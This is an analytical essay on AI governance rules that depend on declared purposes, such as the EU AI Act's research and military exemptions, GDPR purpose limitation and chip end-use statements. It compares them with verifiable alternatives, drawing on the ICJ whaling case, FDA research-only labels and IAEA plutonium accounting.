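# Unverifiable declared purposes in AI governance: exemptions that depend on stated intent, and what could replace them

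## What does it mean for a rule to turn on a declared purpose?

Many AI rules treat the same act differently depending on what the actor says it is for. Suppose two organisations train the same AI model with the same data, code and number of chips, and each runs it on its own premises. An inspector who examined both sets of machines might find no difference between them. But one organisation has recorded that its model serves only scientific research, and the other that its model helps develop its products. The EU AI Act does not apply to models that exist "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so the research organisation is exempt from the whole Act. The product developer is covered, at least on the reading that Pistillo (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defends in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

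A declared purpose is what an actor tells a regulator, supplier or data holder that an activity is for. A purpose-based exemption is a provision that lifts or lightens a rule when an activity has a specified kind of purpose. Declared purposes also affect how rules apply when those rules are not written as exemptions. Under European privacy law, for example, the purpose an organisation states when it collects personal data limits what it may do with the data later.

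### Chips, data centres, training and inference

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training sets the weights. The computer runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over a very large amount of text, images or other data. Developers usually begin with a long pre-training run, which produces a general base model, and then improve that model with shorter post-training. Inference means using the finished model on new inputs, such as a customer's question, without changing the weights.

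Neither the hardware nor any single calculation shows what AI work is for. Training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and both can run on the same AI chips, processors that carry out very many such multiplications at once. Companies install these chips by the thousand in data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast connections between them. An owner can use a chip to train a model in March and answer chatbot customers in April, then lend it to climate scientists in May. Training and inference also mix in reinforcement learning, a common form of post-training, where the model produces answers (inference), software scores them, and the scores determine the next change to the weights (training).

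### Why legislators write such rules

The same conduct can be harmless or harmful, often depending on its purpose. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, gives two examples in its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). In one, a drug company runs a clinical trial on a rare disease and publishes the results. In the other, a retailer studies its online customers to plan its marketing. Both companies analyse records about identifiable people, perhaps with the same statistical software, but the EDPB counts only the trial as scientific research.

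A rule that ignored purpose would have to treat them alike, so it would be either too strict for the trial or too loose for the retailer. The AI Act's drafters worried that strict rules would hamper science. Its preamble commits the Act to "respect freedom of science" and to avoid harming research and development (AI Act Explorer, *Recital 25*). ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies, makes a similar case in copyright law for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large bodies of works or data. It argues that scientists now work with more material than anyone could analyse by hand.

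Purpose-based rules also leave room for defence work and ordinary trade. The European Commission summarises the AI Act as exempting systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever type of body does the work. A chip that could help to design a weapon could also process hospital scans, so a government that banned every sale would give up trade with hospitals as well as with weapons laboratories.

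The case for purpose-based rules is good because purpose is closer to the legislator's actual concern than almost anything else a rule could mention. But the party that knows the purpose best is usually the one that gains from describing it favorably.

### Four regimes that depend on declarations

Besides the AI Act, three bodies of law matter most here. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2016), requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars further processing that is incompatible with those purposes, a principle called purpose limitation. The European Union's copyright directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019), permits text and data mining (TDM) under certain conditions. Export controls on AI chips, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers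 in the United States, rely partly on end-use statements, signed documents in which a buyer declares the chips' purpose and final user.

| Regime | Who declares | To whom | What the declaration unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act exemptions | The developer of the model or system | Usually nobody in advance; an authority that asks | Freedom from the Act, for example for purely scientific models |
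| GDPR purpose limitation | The organisation that decides why and how to use the data | The people the data describe; a privacy regulator that asks | Use within the stated purpose, and reuse for compatible ones, which include research |
| TDM exceptions | The organisation that copies the works | Usually nobody, until a rightsholder objects | Copying without permission; for research bodies, even against a rightsholder's wishes |
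| Chip end-use controls | The buyer | The supplier and, where a licence is necessary, BIS | Shipment of the chips |

In the "to whom" column, only the chip buyer routinely gives a statement to someone who can refuse the deal. An AI developer classifies its own model, and a body that mines copyrighted articles may not have to explain itself to anyone until a publisher sues. "Declared" therefore covers everything from a signed form to a line in a research plan that no outsider has read.

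### What else a rule can turn on

Legislators have other hooks to hang a rule on, and most statutes use several.

A rule can depend on conduct, capability or quantity instead of declared purpose. Article 2(8) of the AI Act uses conduct. It exempts research, testing and development that take place before a system is placed on the market or put into service. Either event ends the exemption, and if the event is a public release, anyone can see it. Export rules for chips start from capability, measured by how fast a chip computes, whatever the buyer wants it for. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, sets a quantity. As Pistillo points out, it reserves the term "scientific research and development" for work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, so a company that handles fifty tonnes a year cannot use the label, whatever its purpose.

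A rule can depend on who is acting, as in copyright. According to the legal scholars Margoni and Kretschmer, Article 3 of the directive covers research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, whereas Article 4 is open to anyone. In exchange, the law firm Reed Smith (2024) notes, rightsholders can opt out of Article 4. Finally, a rule can apply only after an effect has occurred, as when liability law makes whoever caused damage pay for it.

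The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, combines these hooks. It added a ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of real people without their consent. A company may not market such a system if making those images is its intended purpose, meaning the use the company specifies in its documentation and promotional material. The ban also applies if the system's design or capabilities make the images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards, so an innocent description in the manual does not exempt the company. For the person or firm that uses the system, however, the ban depends on purpose alone.

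A verifiable substitute is an observable fact that takes the place of a declared purpose, such as location, quantity or release to users. Rules that use substitutes can still be evaded. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, recall that when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals, which produced similar crops but fell outside the rule. Quantity limits can also exclude people whom an exemption should cover. Pistillo observes that the Large Hadron Collider does science with no product in view, but not at laboratory scale. And a test based on identity sometimes still depends on purpose, since one way to qualify as a research organisation under the copyright directive is to pursue a public interest mission that a member state recognises.

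### Four reasons why a purpose may be uncheckable

People who complain that declared purposes are unverifiable often mean quite different things, and the differences matter because the remedies differ.

A purpose is a state of mind, and people in the same organisation can have different ones. A scientist may want a paper and a finance director a product, yet both approve the same training run. The EDPB accepts that genuine research may also serve commercial interests. The AI Act's exemption is stricter, because "sole purpose" requires a developer to show that it has no other aim, which is hard to prove. But courts often infer intentions from documents and behaviour, and under the draft guidelines an organisation that invokes the research rules must be able to demonstrate its purpose. A research plan, an ethics review and a published paper all count as evidence. A determined organisation can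 produce these on request, so requiring them makes pretending harder but not impossible.

Many declarations concern the future. A buyer who signs a form before the chips ship is making a forecast or a promise, which an inspector cannot yet check against any fact. Honest researchers have the same problem. The EDPB acknowledges that they may not fully know their purposes when they collect data, and it would let them ask for "broad consent" to an area of research instead of a named project. Pistillo raises the AI-specific problem that a general training method developed in research may end up being used for the next generation of commercial models, whatever the researchers intended. Only a later check can help in these cases, however good the inspection is at signing.

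Sometimes the fact exists but the checker cannot see it. For example, the chips may be running in a building abroad, or a copy of the dataset may sit on a private server, and the people inside know what is going on. This problem of access looks the most tractable of the four, because visits, logs or outside measurements could in principle solve it.

A declared purpose may be hardest to judge when its category has no agreed boundary, because the answer can remain unclear even with complete access. "Scientific research" is the leading example. The EDPB acknowledges that no universally agreed definition exists and offers six factors: systematic method, ethical standards, verifiability and transparency, independence, the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing, and the potential to contribute something new. An activity that meets all six is presumed to be research. If it meets fewer,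 the organisation must argue its case, and regulators must judge a matter of degree, since each factor present strengthens that case.

Wyber (2026), of the research and library group Knowledge Rights 21, writes in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU instrument defines research in its operative provisions. This is slightly too strong, because REACH contains a definition, but that definition is built around tonnes of chemicals and is little help with software. The European Commission proposed a definition for the GDPR in November 2025. Wyber reports that some members of the European Parliament want the text to confirm that developing, training and testing AI can be research, while others want to exclude AI development altogether. The two members in charge of the file have tabled opposing definitions, one based on the OECD's template for research and development and the other limited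 to autonomous work in the public interest.

The member states settled their own negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026). Five weeks later, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* was still urging negotiators to define research by its methods and not by its expected applications. So at the end of November 2026, European legislators were still arguing over whether training an AI model is scientific research, and the exemption in the opening example may depend on the answer.

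### The lie, the change of use and the favourable reading

When a declared purpose and the real use come apart, one of three things has usually happened.

The simplest way a declared purpose can fail is that the person or company declaring it lies. For example, a trading company signs a statement that its chips will go to a university when it has already agreed to sell them to someone else. Emails, invoices or a witness can prove that the statement was false when the company signed it. Penalties work well against this kind of failure, provided that the chance of detection is high enough to deter people.

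An honest declaration can also stop being true. A laboratory may truthfully declare that it is training a model for a scientific paper, then later put the model online beside the paper, as AI researchers commonly do. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) argues that publishing the model may void the exemption and expose the researchers to the Act's obligations, even though they deceived no one. Yew and colleagues describe a less innocent change of purpose inside companies, where one team may do both research and product work and datasets marked for research only are sometimes used commercially. A manager who moves work into the research department, knowing that some of it will probably end up in products, commits what they call "willful blindness", which is somewhere between a change of plan and a lie. Punishing false statements does little in these cases,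 because the original statement was true or nearly so. The rule needs to impose a duty when the purpose changes.

In a favourable reading, the actor describes its conduct accurately and its purpose does not change, but it picks the most convenient meaning of a vague word. Yew and colleagues use "avoision" for conduct that keeps to the letter of a law while defeating its intent. Their best-known example is Japan's whaling fleet, which killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for scientific research in the international whaling rules. Such readings sometimes fail. Yew and colleagues note that several defendants in American patent cases lost after trying to pass off revenue-raising activity as "experimental use".

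Their argument about the AI Act is mostly a prediction, because in mid-2025 they found little documented avoision of such a new law. But the incentive is clear. A favourable reading of the law is harder to punish than a lie, since the person who offers it may sincerely believe it and may even be right until somebody draws the boundary.

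## How can a stated purpose be tested, and when does a false one pay?

A penalty for lying deters only people who think they might be caught. Suppose a company gains an amount g from a false declaration, such as the compliance costs it avoids. The authorities detect the lie with probability p, and if they do, the company loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The company's average gain from lying is (1 − p)g − pF, so lying pays when p is below g/(g + F).

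Becker (1974) founded the economic study of law-breaking on this sort of calculation in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. An offender considers the chance of punishment and its size together, so a state can make up for lowering one by raising the other. Since inspectors cost money and high fines do not, this seems to favour rare inspections and very large penalties.

How enormous depends on how good the inspections are. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

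| Share of declarations that inspectors examine | Share of false ones they recognise | Chance of detection (p) | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 2.5% | 39 times the gain |
| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 199 times the gain |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 3 times the gain |
| 100% | 10% | 10% | 9 times the gain |

With the numbers in the top row, a company that saves €1 million by lying has to face a penalty of more than €39 million. Staged evidence, such as servers that a smuggler sets up for the inspector's visit, could cut the recognition rate from 50% to 10%, which would raise the required penalty to more than €199 million. More visits help less if the inspectors are easy to fool. If they recognise only one lie in ten, the penalty must be over nine times the gain even if they visit every declarant in the country.

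A trading company with €200,000 in the bank cannot pay a €39 million fine, and its owners can close it instead. Such large fines also put honest people at risk, because inspectors make mistakes. If inspectors examine 5% of declarations and wrongly condemn 1% of the honest ones they examine, an honest laboratory has a one in 2,000 chance of being fined. With a fine of 199 times the exemption's value, its expected loss is about a tenth of that value, and a cautious director might prefer to do without the exemption.

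The formula also assumes that the declared purpose is a lie. If the declarer has instead interpreted a vague word in its own favour, p is even lower, because an inspector who has seen everything may still be unable to prove a breach.

### Statements, signals and audits

A regulator could try simply asking what the purpose is. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much a listener learns from a better-informed speaker whose interests differ from the listener's. Economists call the speaker's messages cheap talk if they are free to send and not binding.

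A standard example of the model fits research exemptions quite well. In it, a project's true scientific character is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The regulator wants to grant exactly that much freedom, while the organisation always wants 0.1 more. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the freedom granted and the freedom it wants. If the regulator took exact reports at face value, every organisation would add 0.1 to its number, so the regulator would stop believing them.

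The organisation can credibly report only whether its project lies above or below 0.3. The regulator answers "below" with 0.15 and "above" with 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. An organisation exactly at 0.3 would like 0.4, which is equally far from both answers, so it gains nothing by choosing the wrong message. If the two sides' interests move further apart, so that the organisation wants at least 0.25 more than the regulator would grant, its messages carry no information.

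*Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) illustrates the problem with the case of Henry Blodget, an analyst at the bank Merrill Lynch during the technology-stock bubble. Blodget rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell) and gave no internet stock a 4 or a 5 between 1999 and 2001. Merrill Lynch wanted business from at least one of the firms he rated, and he disparaged that firm's shares in private emails while publicly recommending them. An investor who understood the incentives would have discounted the ratings.

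But people do not always discount claims they should, even though in theory enemies ignore each other's cheap talk completely. Crawford gives the example of 1944, when the Allies used inflatable tanks to fake invasion preparations in the Thames Estuary and the Germans believed them. He explains such cases by assuming that people think only a few steps ahead about each other's reasoning. A regulator who reasons this way may be worse off with a declaration than without one.

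Lying on an official form is often an offence, so a false declaration to an authority usually risks a penalty. But the expected penalty is only pF, where p is the small chance of detection and F is the penalty if caught.

A regulator can also ask for something expensive. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, studied employers who can see an applicant's education but not their productivity. In his example, less productive workers are worth 1 to an employer and more productive workers are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less productive 1 and the more productive 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. Getting 1.5 units then raises a worker's pay by 1. It costs the more productive only 0.75, so they enrol, but it would cost the less productive 1.5, so they don't. Employers can therefore use education to tell the groups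 apart, even if it teaches the workers nothing.

The signal works only because one group gives up more than the other to send it. An academic group loses little by publishing its code and results, since it wants to publish anyway, whereas a company that hopes to sell its model would be handing it to competitors. An ethics form takes both groups the same effort, so it can't distinguish them. Even publication is an imperfect signal for AI, because some companies give models away for commercial reasons, and under the AI Act releasing a model may void the exemption that the researchers want. Signals can also be wasteful. Spence shows that any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate his two groups, and that the higher requirements in that range only add to the burden on the productive workers.

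Money can also buy audits. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) models a contract in which one party privately learns how well it has done, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit. Without random audits, the best arrangement is to audit only reports of bad results, because those are the reports used to claim relief. Under insurance with a deductible, for example, the policyholder absorbs small losses without a claim, and the insurer checks the large ones. Townsend then shows that random audits can do better, because the threat of an audit keeps people honest while the insurer pays for fewer audits.

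For purpose-based exemptions, this suggests auditing the organisations that claim the exemption, not those that accept the full rule, and not offering exemptions that are worth less than the audit costs. But Townsend assumes that an audit always reveals the truth. An auditor can measure the loss from a warehouse fire, but may recognise only half of all false purposes, or a tenth. The penalties in the table then have to make up for the ones the auditor misses.

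A regulator can take a middle way between believing a statement and auditing it by making the organisation responsible for producing the evidence and counting gaps against it. This uses the reasoning of an older line of theory that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk. In those models, people can withhold information but cannot falsify it, and silence is revealing because a listener will wonder why anyone with a good record would hide it.

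### How a court tested "scientific research" on whales

Courts infer intent from outward facts. A jury deciding whether a man carried a crowbar in order to burgle a house looks at the hour, the gloves and the map in his pocket. If juries can do this, then outward facts can also support or contradict a declared purpose, and calling it "unverifiable" goes too far. *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) is probably the best test of this view, because the International Court of Justice, the United Nations' main court, had to decide whether a large and well-documented whaling programme was really for science.

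The international whaling convention of 1946 lets a government permit its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", and exempts that killing from its other rules. A ban on commercial whaling took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season. The next season, Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A second programme, JARPA II, followed immediately in 2005. The convention allows the sale of meat from research whales, and Japan sold it. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

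The Court declined to define scientific research but accepted that JARPA II, in which scientists systematically collected data, broadly counted as research. To decide whether the killing of whales was "for purposes of" research, it asked whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". It took Japan's aims as written, without judging their scientific merit, and expected Japan to explain the objective basis for its permits.

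The programme could still qualify if officials had other reasons for wanting the hunt, such as jobs. But the research aims alone had to justify its scale, so Japan could not kill extra whales to fund the research. This test is more forgiving than the "sole purpose" test in the AI Act and much easier to apply, since a court can compare a plan with its stated aims without having to determine anyone's motives.

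For most of the case, Japan argued that judges could only check whether a decision was arbitrary or made in bad faith, and could not properly appraise scientific policy. Near the end of the hearings, it accepted that a state's decision had to be objectively reasonable.

The most damaging evidence concerned sample sizes. JARPA II aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the number in the last years of the earlier programme, along with 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. The Court examined the statistics in Japan's research plan. One aim was to detect changes in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant. Detecting a 1.5% rate of decline from a starting level of 90% required 663 whales a year over six years, but only 87 a year over twelve. Detecting a 2% rate of decline over six years required 348 a year.

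Japan chose a six-year period for the minke whales, and its other choices also kept leading to a total of about 850, but the plan hardly explained these choices. Australia said Japan had picked 850 first and "retro-fitted" the science, and the Court found that the lack of explanation supported this claim. Japan's expert witness called the six-year period "arbitrary". He also thought money had influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that.

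The sample sizes for the larger species were too low. The plan's own minimum for one central measurement was 131 whales of each of these species a year, based on a twelve-year period, but the sample was set at 50. Yet Japan justified the large minke catch by the need to model competition among all three species, and the plan was due for review after six years.

The actual catches further weakened Japan's case. Its ships took 853 minke whales in the first season, but the average over all the seasons was only about 450 a year, and in 2012–13 they took 103. They killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan attributed the shortfall to sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire aboard its main ship. The Court thought that sabotage might have contributed, but noted that catches were already down to 505 and 551 in the two seasons before the incidents Japan cited. More importantly,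 Japan never revised its targets or aims, and it said that the smaller catches could still produce useful results, which made it hard to see why the research had needed 850 minke whales a year.

By the time of the hearings, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from seven and two whales and did not address the programme's objectives. It had no study showing that it had considered replacing some of the killing with non-lethal methods, such as taking tissue samples from live whales. In 2012 the head of its Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for "a stable supply of minke whale meat".

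The Court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research and that Japan had broken the ban on commercial whaling. It ordered Japan to revoke the permits and grant no more for JARPA II. It refused to issue a broader order against all unscientific permits because every member of the convention already had a duty not to grant them.

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In late 2015 it sent the fleet back under a new programme, with a quota of 333 minke whales a year and a longer justification for that number. An expert panel of the International Whaling Commission had already found that the proposal did not establish a need to kill whales. By then Japan had also stopped accepting the Court's jurisdiction over disputes about living resources of the sea, which made a second lawsuit much harder. In 2019 it left the Commission,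 ended the Antarctic hunt and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters.

The test worked in that judges exposed a declared purpose that did not fit the facts. But the ruling came more than eight years after the first JARPA II permits, and Japan could learn from it how to write a better plan. The test depended on a research plan with its statistical workings, which Japan had to submit for scientific review, and on a count of the whales killed each season. Such records are unusual outside treaty regimes. The test also required a government willing to pursue the case for four years and a court with power over the defendant. An authority could apply the same reasoning to an AI laboratory by asking why a study of small language models needed ten thousand chips. However, a developer that classifies its own model as research may have no plan on file to compare with the number of chips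 it used.

### Research-only labels on medical tests

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) routinely makes such inferences. It regulates diagnostic tests as medical devices, and most new ones need its clearance or approval. A manufacturer can sell a test product that is still in the laboratory research phase without either if the label reads "For Research Use Only. Not for use in diagnostic procedures." This label is a declared purpose, and printing it costs almost nothing.

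For this reason the FDA does not treat the label as decisive. Its regulations define intended use by the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the product's labelling. Evidence of that intent includes their statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. Under guidance from 2013, a manufacturer undermines a research-only label if it advertises how well the product diagnoses a disease, explains how to interpret patients' results, or helps a clinical laboratory validate the product for use on patients. The FDA had already looked beyond the label in 2010, when it wrote to Illumina, which makes equipment for reading DNA, objecting that it was knowingly supplying research-only products to 23andMe and deCODE Genetics. Both companies sold genetic tests to the public.

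The FDA has had more trouble deciding how responsible a seller is for what its customers do with its products. In a 2011 draft of the guidance, it told manufacturers to stop selling research-only products to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. Industry objected, partly because a hospital laboratory may use the same materials for research and diagnosis, and the FDA dropped the instruction from the final version. In 2021 it also amended its regulations to clarify that a company is not treated as intending a new use for an approved product solely because it knows that doctors use the product that way.

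This approach relies on the evidence that selling a product creates. A company that wants clinical customers has to tell them what the product does, and the FDA can read the advertisements, inspect the factory and ask who bought the goods. When a company trains an AI model for its own staff, it has no customers to persuade, so the evidence of its purpose is in internal records such as emails and budgets. An authority needs the power to demand those records and a reason to look.

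### From peaceful purposes to counting plutonium

Nuclear regulators at first relied on declared purposes, then largely stopped. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later called CIRUS, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes. The agreement with Canada did not give international inspectors the right to check.

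On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert, using plutonium from the Canadian-supplied CIRUS reactor, and called the test a peaceful nuclear explosion. That description was more plausible then than it sounds now, because the United States and the Soviet Union had both tested nuclear explosives for digging and mining. Canada did not accept that its agreement with India allowed peaceful explosions and had warned India of this in 1971, but Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had declined to settle the agreement's meaning in advance over what she called a hypothetical contingency. Proof of India's intent came only in 1997, 23 years after the test, when Raja Ramanna, the physicist who had led the project, said publicly that the device had been a bomb.

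The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 had already closed this gap for its members, but India never joined. The treaty forbids states without nuclear weapons from making "nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices", so a peaceful motive for an explosion is no defence.

Inspection under the treaty follows the same principle. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) signs agreements with member states to detect, in good time, the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material to weapons or "for purposes unknown". Because the agreements cover unknown purposes, inspectors have to show only that plutonium is missing, not what the state wanted it for.

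The method resembles a shop's stocktaking. An operator adds what it received to its opening stock, then subtracts what it shipped and what it still has at the end. Suppose a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40, ships 30 and finishes with 107. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. IAEA inspectors check the books against their own measurements and samples, and use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits. They treat eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within about a month, since a state could turn it into a weapon quickly.

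Measurement errors limit the method in large plants. If a plant processes eight tonnes of plutonium a year, a 1% measurement uncertainty amounts to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan acknowledged that it could not account for about 206 kilograms of the plutonium its Tokai reprocessing plant should have separated since 1977. Later analysis explained most of the gap without any theft or diversion, but the episode shows how much plutonium can go unaccounted for even when everyone involved is honest.

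Accounting also misses material that nobody has declared. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme while IAEA inspectors regularly verified its declared stocks. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more sites and lets them collect environmental samples, which may contain traces of undeclared work. Inspectors also cannot tell from a correct count what a state will do later. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December 2002, announced its withdrawal from the treaty the following month, and made weapons from plutonium in fuel that the IAEA had been monitoring.

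Even so, the inspectors have an easier task than the judges in the whaling case. They need regular access and a reliable opening count, but they can report a discrepancy within weeks and do not have to decide what counts as science. Their task is easier because the material is rare, radioactive and cannot be in two places at once. AI chips cannot be in two places at once either, so an authority can at least count them, though a count does not reveal which calculations they perform. Data is harder to track because copying a dataset leaves the original in place, so an inventory check would find nothing missing.

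## How much of the EU AI Act depends on what a developer says a system is for?

A system's declared purpose helps determine whether the AI Act applies to it and, if so, whether it belongs to the high-risk class, which carries most of the duties. The provider makes both judgements first. A provider is the person or organisation that develops a system or model and supplies it under its own name. An authority enforcing the Act usually has to start from the provider's classification, unlike a nuclear inspector, who starts from a measured stock of plutonium.

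The European Union amended the Act in July 2026, postponing the high-risk rules and reducing some paperwork, but it did not change the exemptions for research, development and military work.

### Exemptions from the whole Act

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model only if science was its "sole purpose" both when the provider developed it and when the provider put it into service. A model that a company builds for its products and later lends to a physics group does not qualify, because the company did not develop it for science.

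Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on systems and models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". Placing on the market means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, to someone else or "for own use". A company can therefore spend years developing a product under this exemption.

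The same paragraph ends with a limit: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." A company that wants to try a high-risk recruitment system on actual job applicants must therefore either follow the Act's rules for such tests, which include writing a testing plan, or work in a regulatory sandbox (a trial programme that an authority supervises).

Article 2(3) exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption depends on how a system is used, not on its history. If a company sells the same image-recognition software to an army and a police force, only the army's use is exempt. Under Recital 24 of the preamble, an organisation that takes a military system into civilian or police work must make sure the system complies with the Act. An outsider can see the sale to the police, but would find it much harder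 to learn that an army had begun using its software for something else.

### Getting into the high-risk class, and out of it

Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, marking exams and assessing who can get a loan. A system is in principle high-risk if its intended purpose is on the list. Article 3(12) defines intended purpose as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as specified in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation.

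This definition refers to documents, so an authority does not need to find out what anyone was thinking. Like the makers of research-only medical tests, a provider that wants employers to buy its recruitment software has to tell them what it does, and an authority can read the same marketing material. But a provider can choose its words with the list in mind. Yew and colleagues describe a company that markets a product as a general-purpose model that happens to be useful in schools, rather than as an education system, which could let it reach the same pupils with fewer duties. A provider can also describe its intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who uses the system for anything riskier legally becomes the provider and takes over the obligations.

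Even a system on the Annex III list can leave the high-risk class. Article 6(3) allows this if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it sets out four situations in which a provider can rely on the exit. The system must be intended for

- a "narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
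- detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing a human assessment unless a person properly reviews it; or
- preparing for an assessment that appears on the list.

All four conditions depend on what the provider intends. As the main safeguard, a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their performance at work, is always high-risk regardless of intent. Software that converts CVs into a standard layout could probably avoid the high-risk category, but software that scores the applicants could not, even if its maker described its role as minor.

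The provider makes this assessment itself. Under Article 6(4), it must document its reasons before supplying the system, show them to a national authority on request, and register the system in a public EU database. The European Commission proposed abolishing this registration in November 2025, but the legislators kept it on the ground that it "remains crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". The amending regulation only reduces the information providers must enter. Keeping registration was sensible, because a regulator can hardly ask for a provider's reasons if it doesn't know that the provider has claimed the exemption.

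Nobody knows yet how providers will use the exit, since the amendment also postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. The incentives are easier to estimate. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems. Fines for breaking the Act's high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small ones. The amendment extends the lower limit to somewhat larger firms, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

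A small company with a turnover of €20 million would thus risk at most €600,000. If a false classification saved it €400,000, the formula g/(g + F) gives 0.4, so cheating would pay unless the chance of detection were above 40%. A withdrawal order or lost customers could add to the cost, but the fine alone is a weak deterrent for the firms least able to afford compliance. Another difficulty is that Article 80 provides for fines when a provider has misclassified a system "in order to circumvent" the requirements. A provider that can present its mistake as an honest reading of "narrow procedural task" therefore has a defence, at least until an authority orders it to correct the classification.

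The 2026 amendment also shows how a law can use a provider's intention but include a check on it. AI can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device. A component now has a safety function if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks, and software used solely for convenience or efficiency does not count. But whatever the provider intended, a component still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, which an engineer can test.

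### A model that never leaves the company

The hardest case for the Act is a model that only its developer uses. It has no customers, so there may be no brochure or instructions that state its purpose. Advanced models normally go through this stage. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a later version of Pistillo's analysis for Apollo Research, reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that the best internal models are on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

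The Act doesn't mention internal deployment, and Pistillo calls it an open question whether the Act covers it. His case that it does is stronger for AI systems than for the models inside them. The Act applies to a provider that puts a system into service in the EU, and the definition of "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. A developer that gives its Paris office an in-house tool seems to do this. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, a position paper that warns the Act could reach too far, also treats systems developed for in-house use as put into service.

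The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can do a wide range of tasks. It applies to these providers only when they place a model on the market, which in ordinary language would exclude a model that a company keeps for itself. Pistillo points to Recital 97, under which a provider that builds its own model into its own system, and puts that system into service, should count as having placed the model on the market. In practice, nearly every useful internal model will be part of a system, because a model cannot do much without software that gives it access to files, tools or computing power.

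The same recital exempts models used for "purely internal processes" if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exemption never applies to models with systemic risk, the most capable class, which the Act identifies partly by the amount of computing power used in training.

This argument relies heavily on a recital, which is a weakness because recitals can help a court interpret an article but cannot override one. Pistillo adds that the alternative reading would be perverse, because the Act would then cover a company's modest in-house systems but not its most powerful ones. That is a good reason for a court to prefer his reading, though legislators do sometimes leave such gaps.

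Whether the Act applies also depends on location. A developer in California may be covered if its European staff use the internal system, or if it sends them the system's output for use in the EU. If neither happens, the Act does not apply to the system.

### Scientific research and product research

If the Act does cover internal use, the main exemption available to the developer would be Article 2(6). Whether it applied would depend on the meaning of "scientific research and development", which the Act does not define. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the resulting system goes into use.

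Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU chemicals regulation, which uses both scale and purpose to separate scientific research from product and process research. Scientific research has a one-tonne limit. Product and process research means any scientific development related to making a product or developing a substance further, and it can take place in a pilot plant or in full production. Official guidance gives the example of a company scaling up a manufacturing process.

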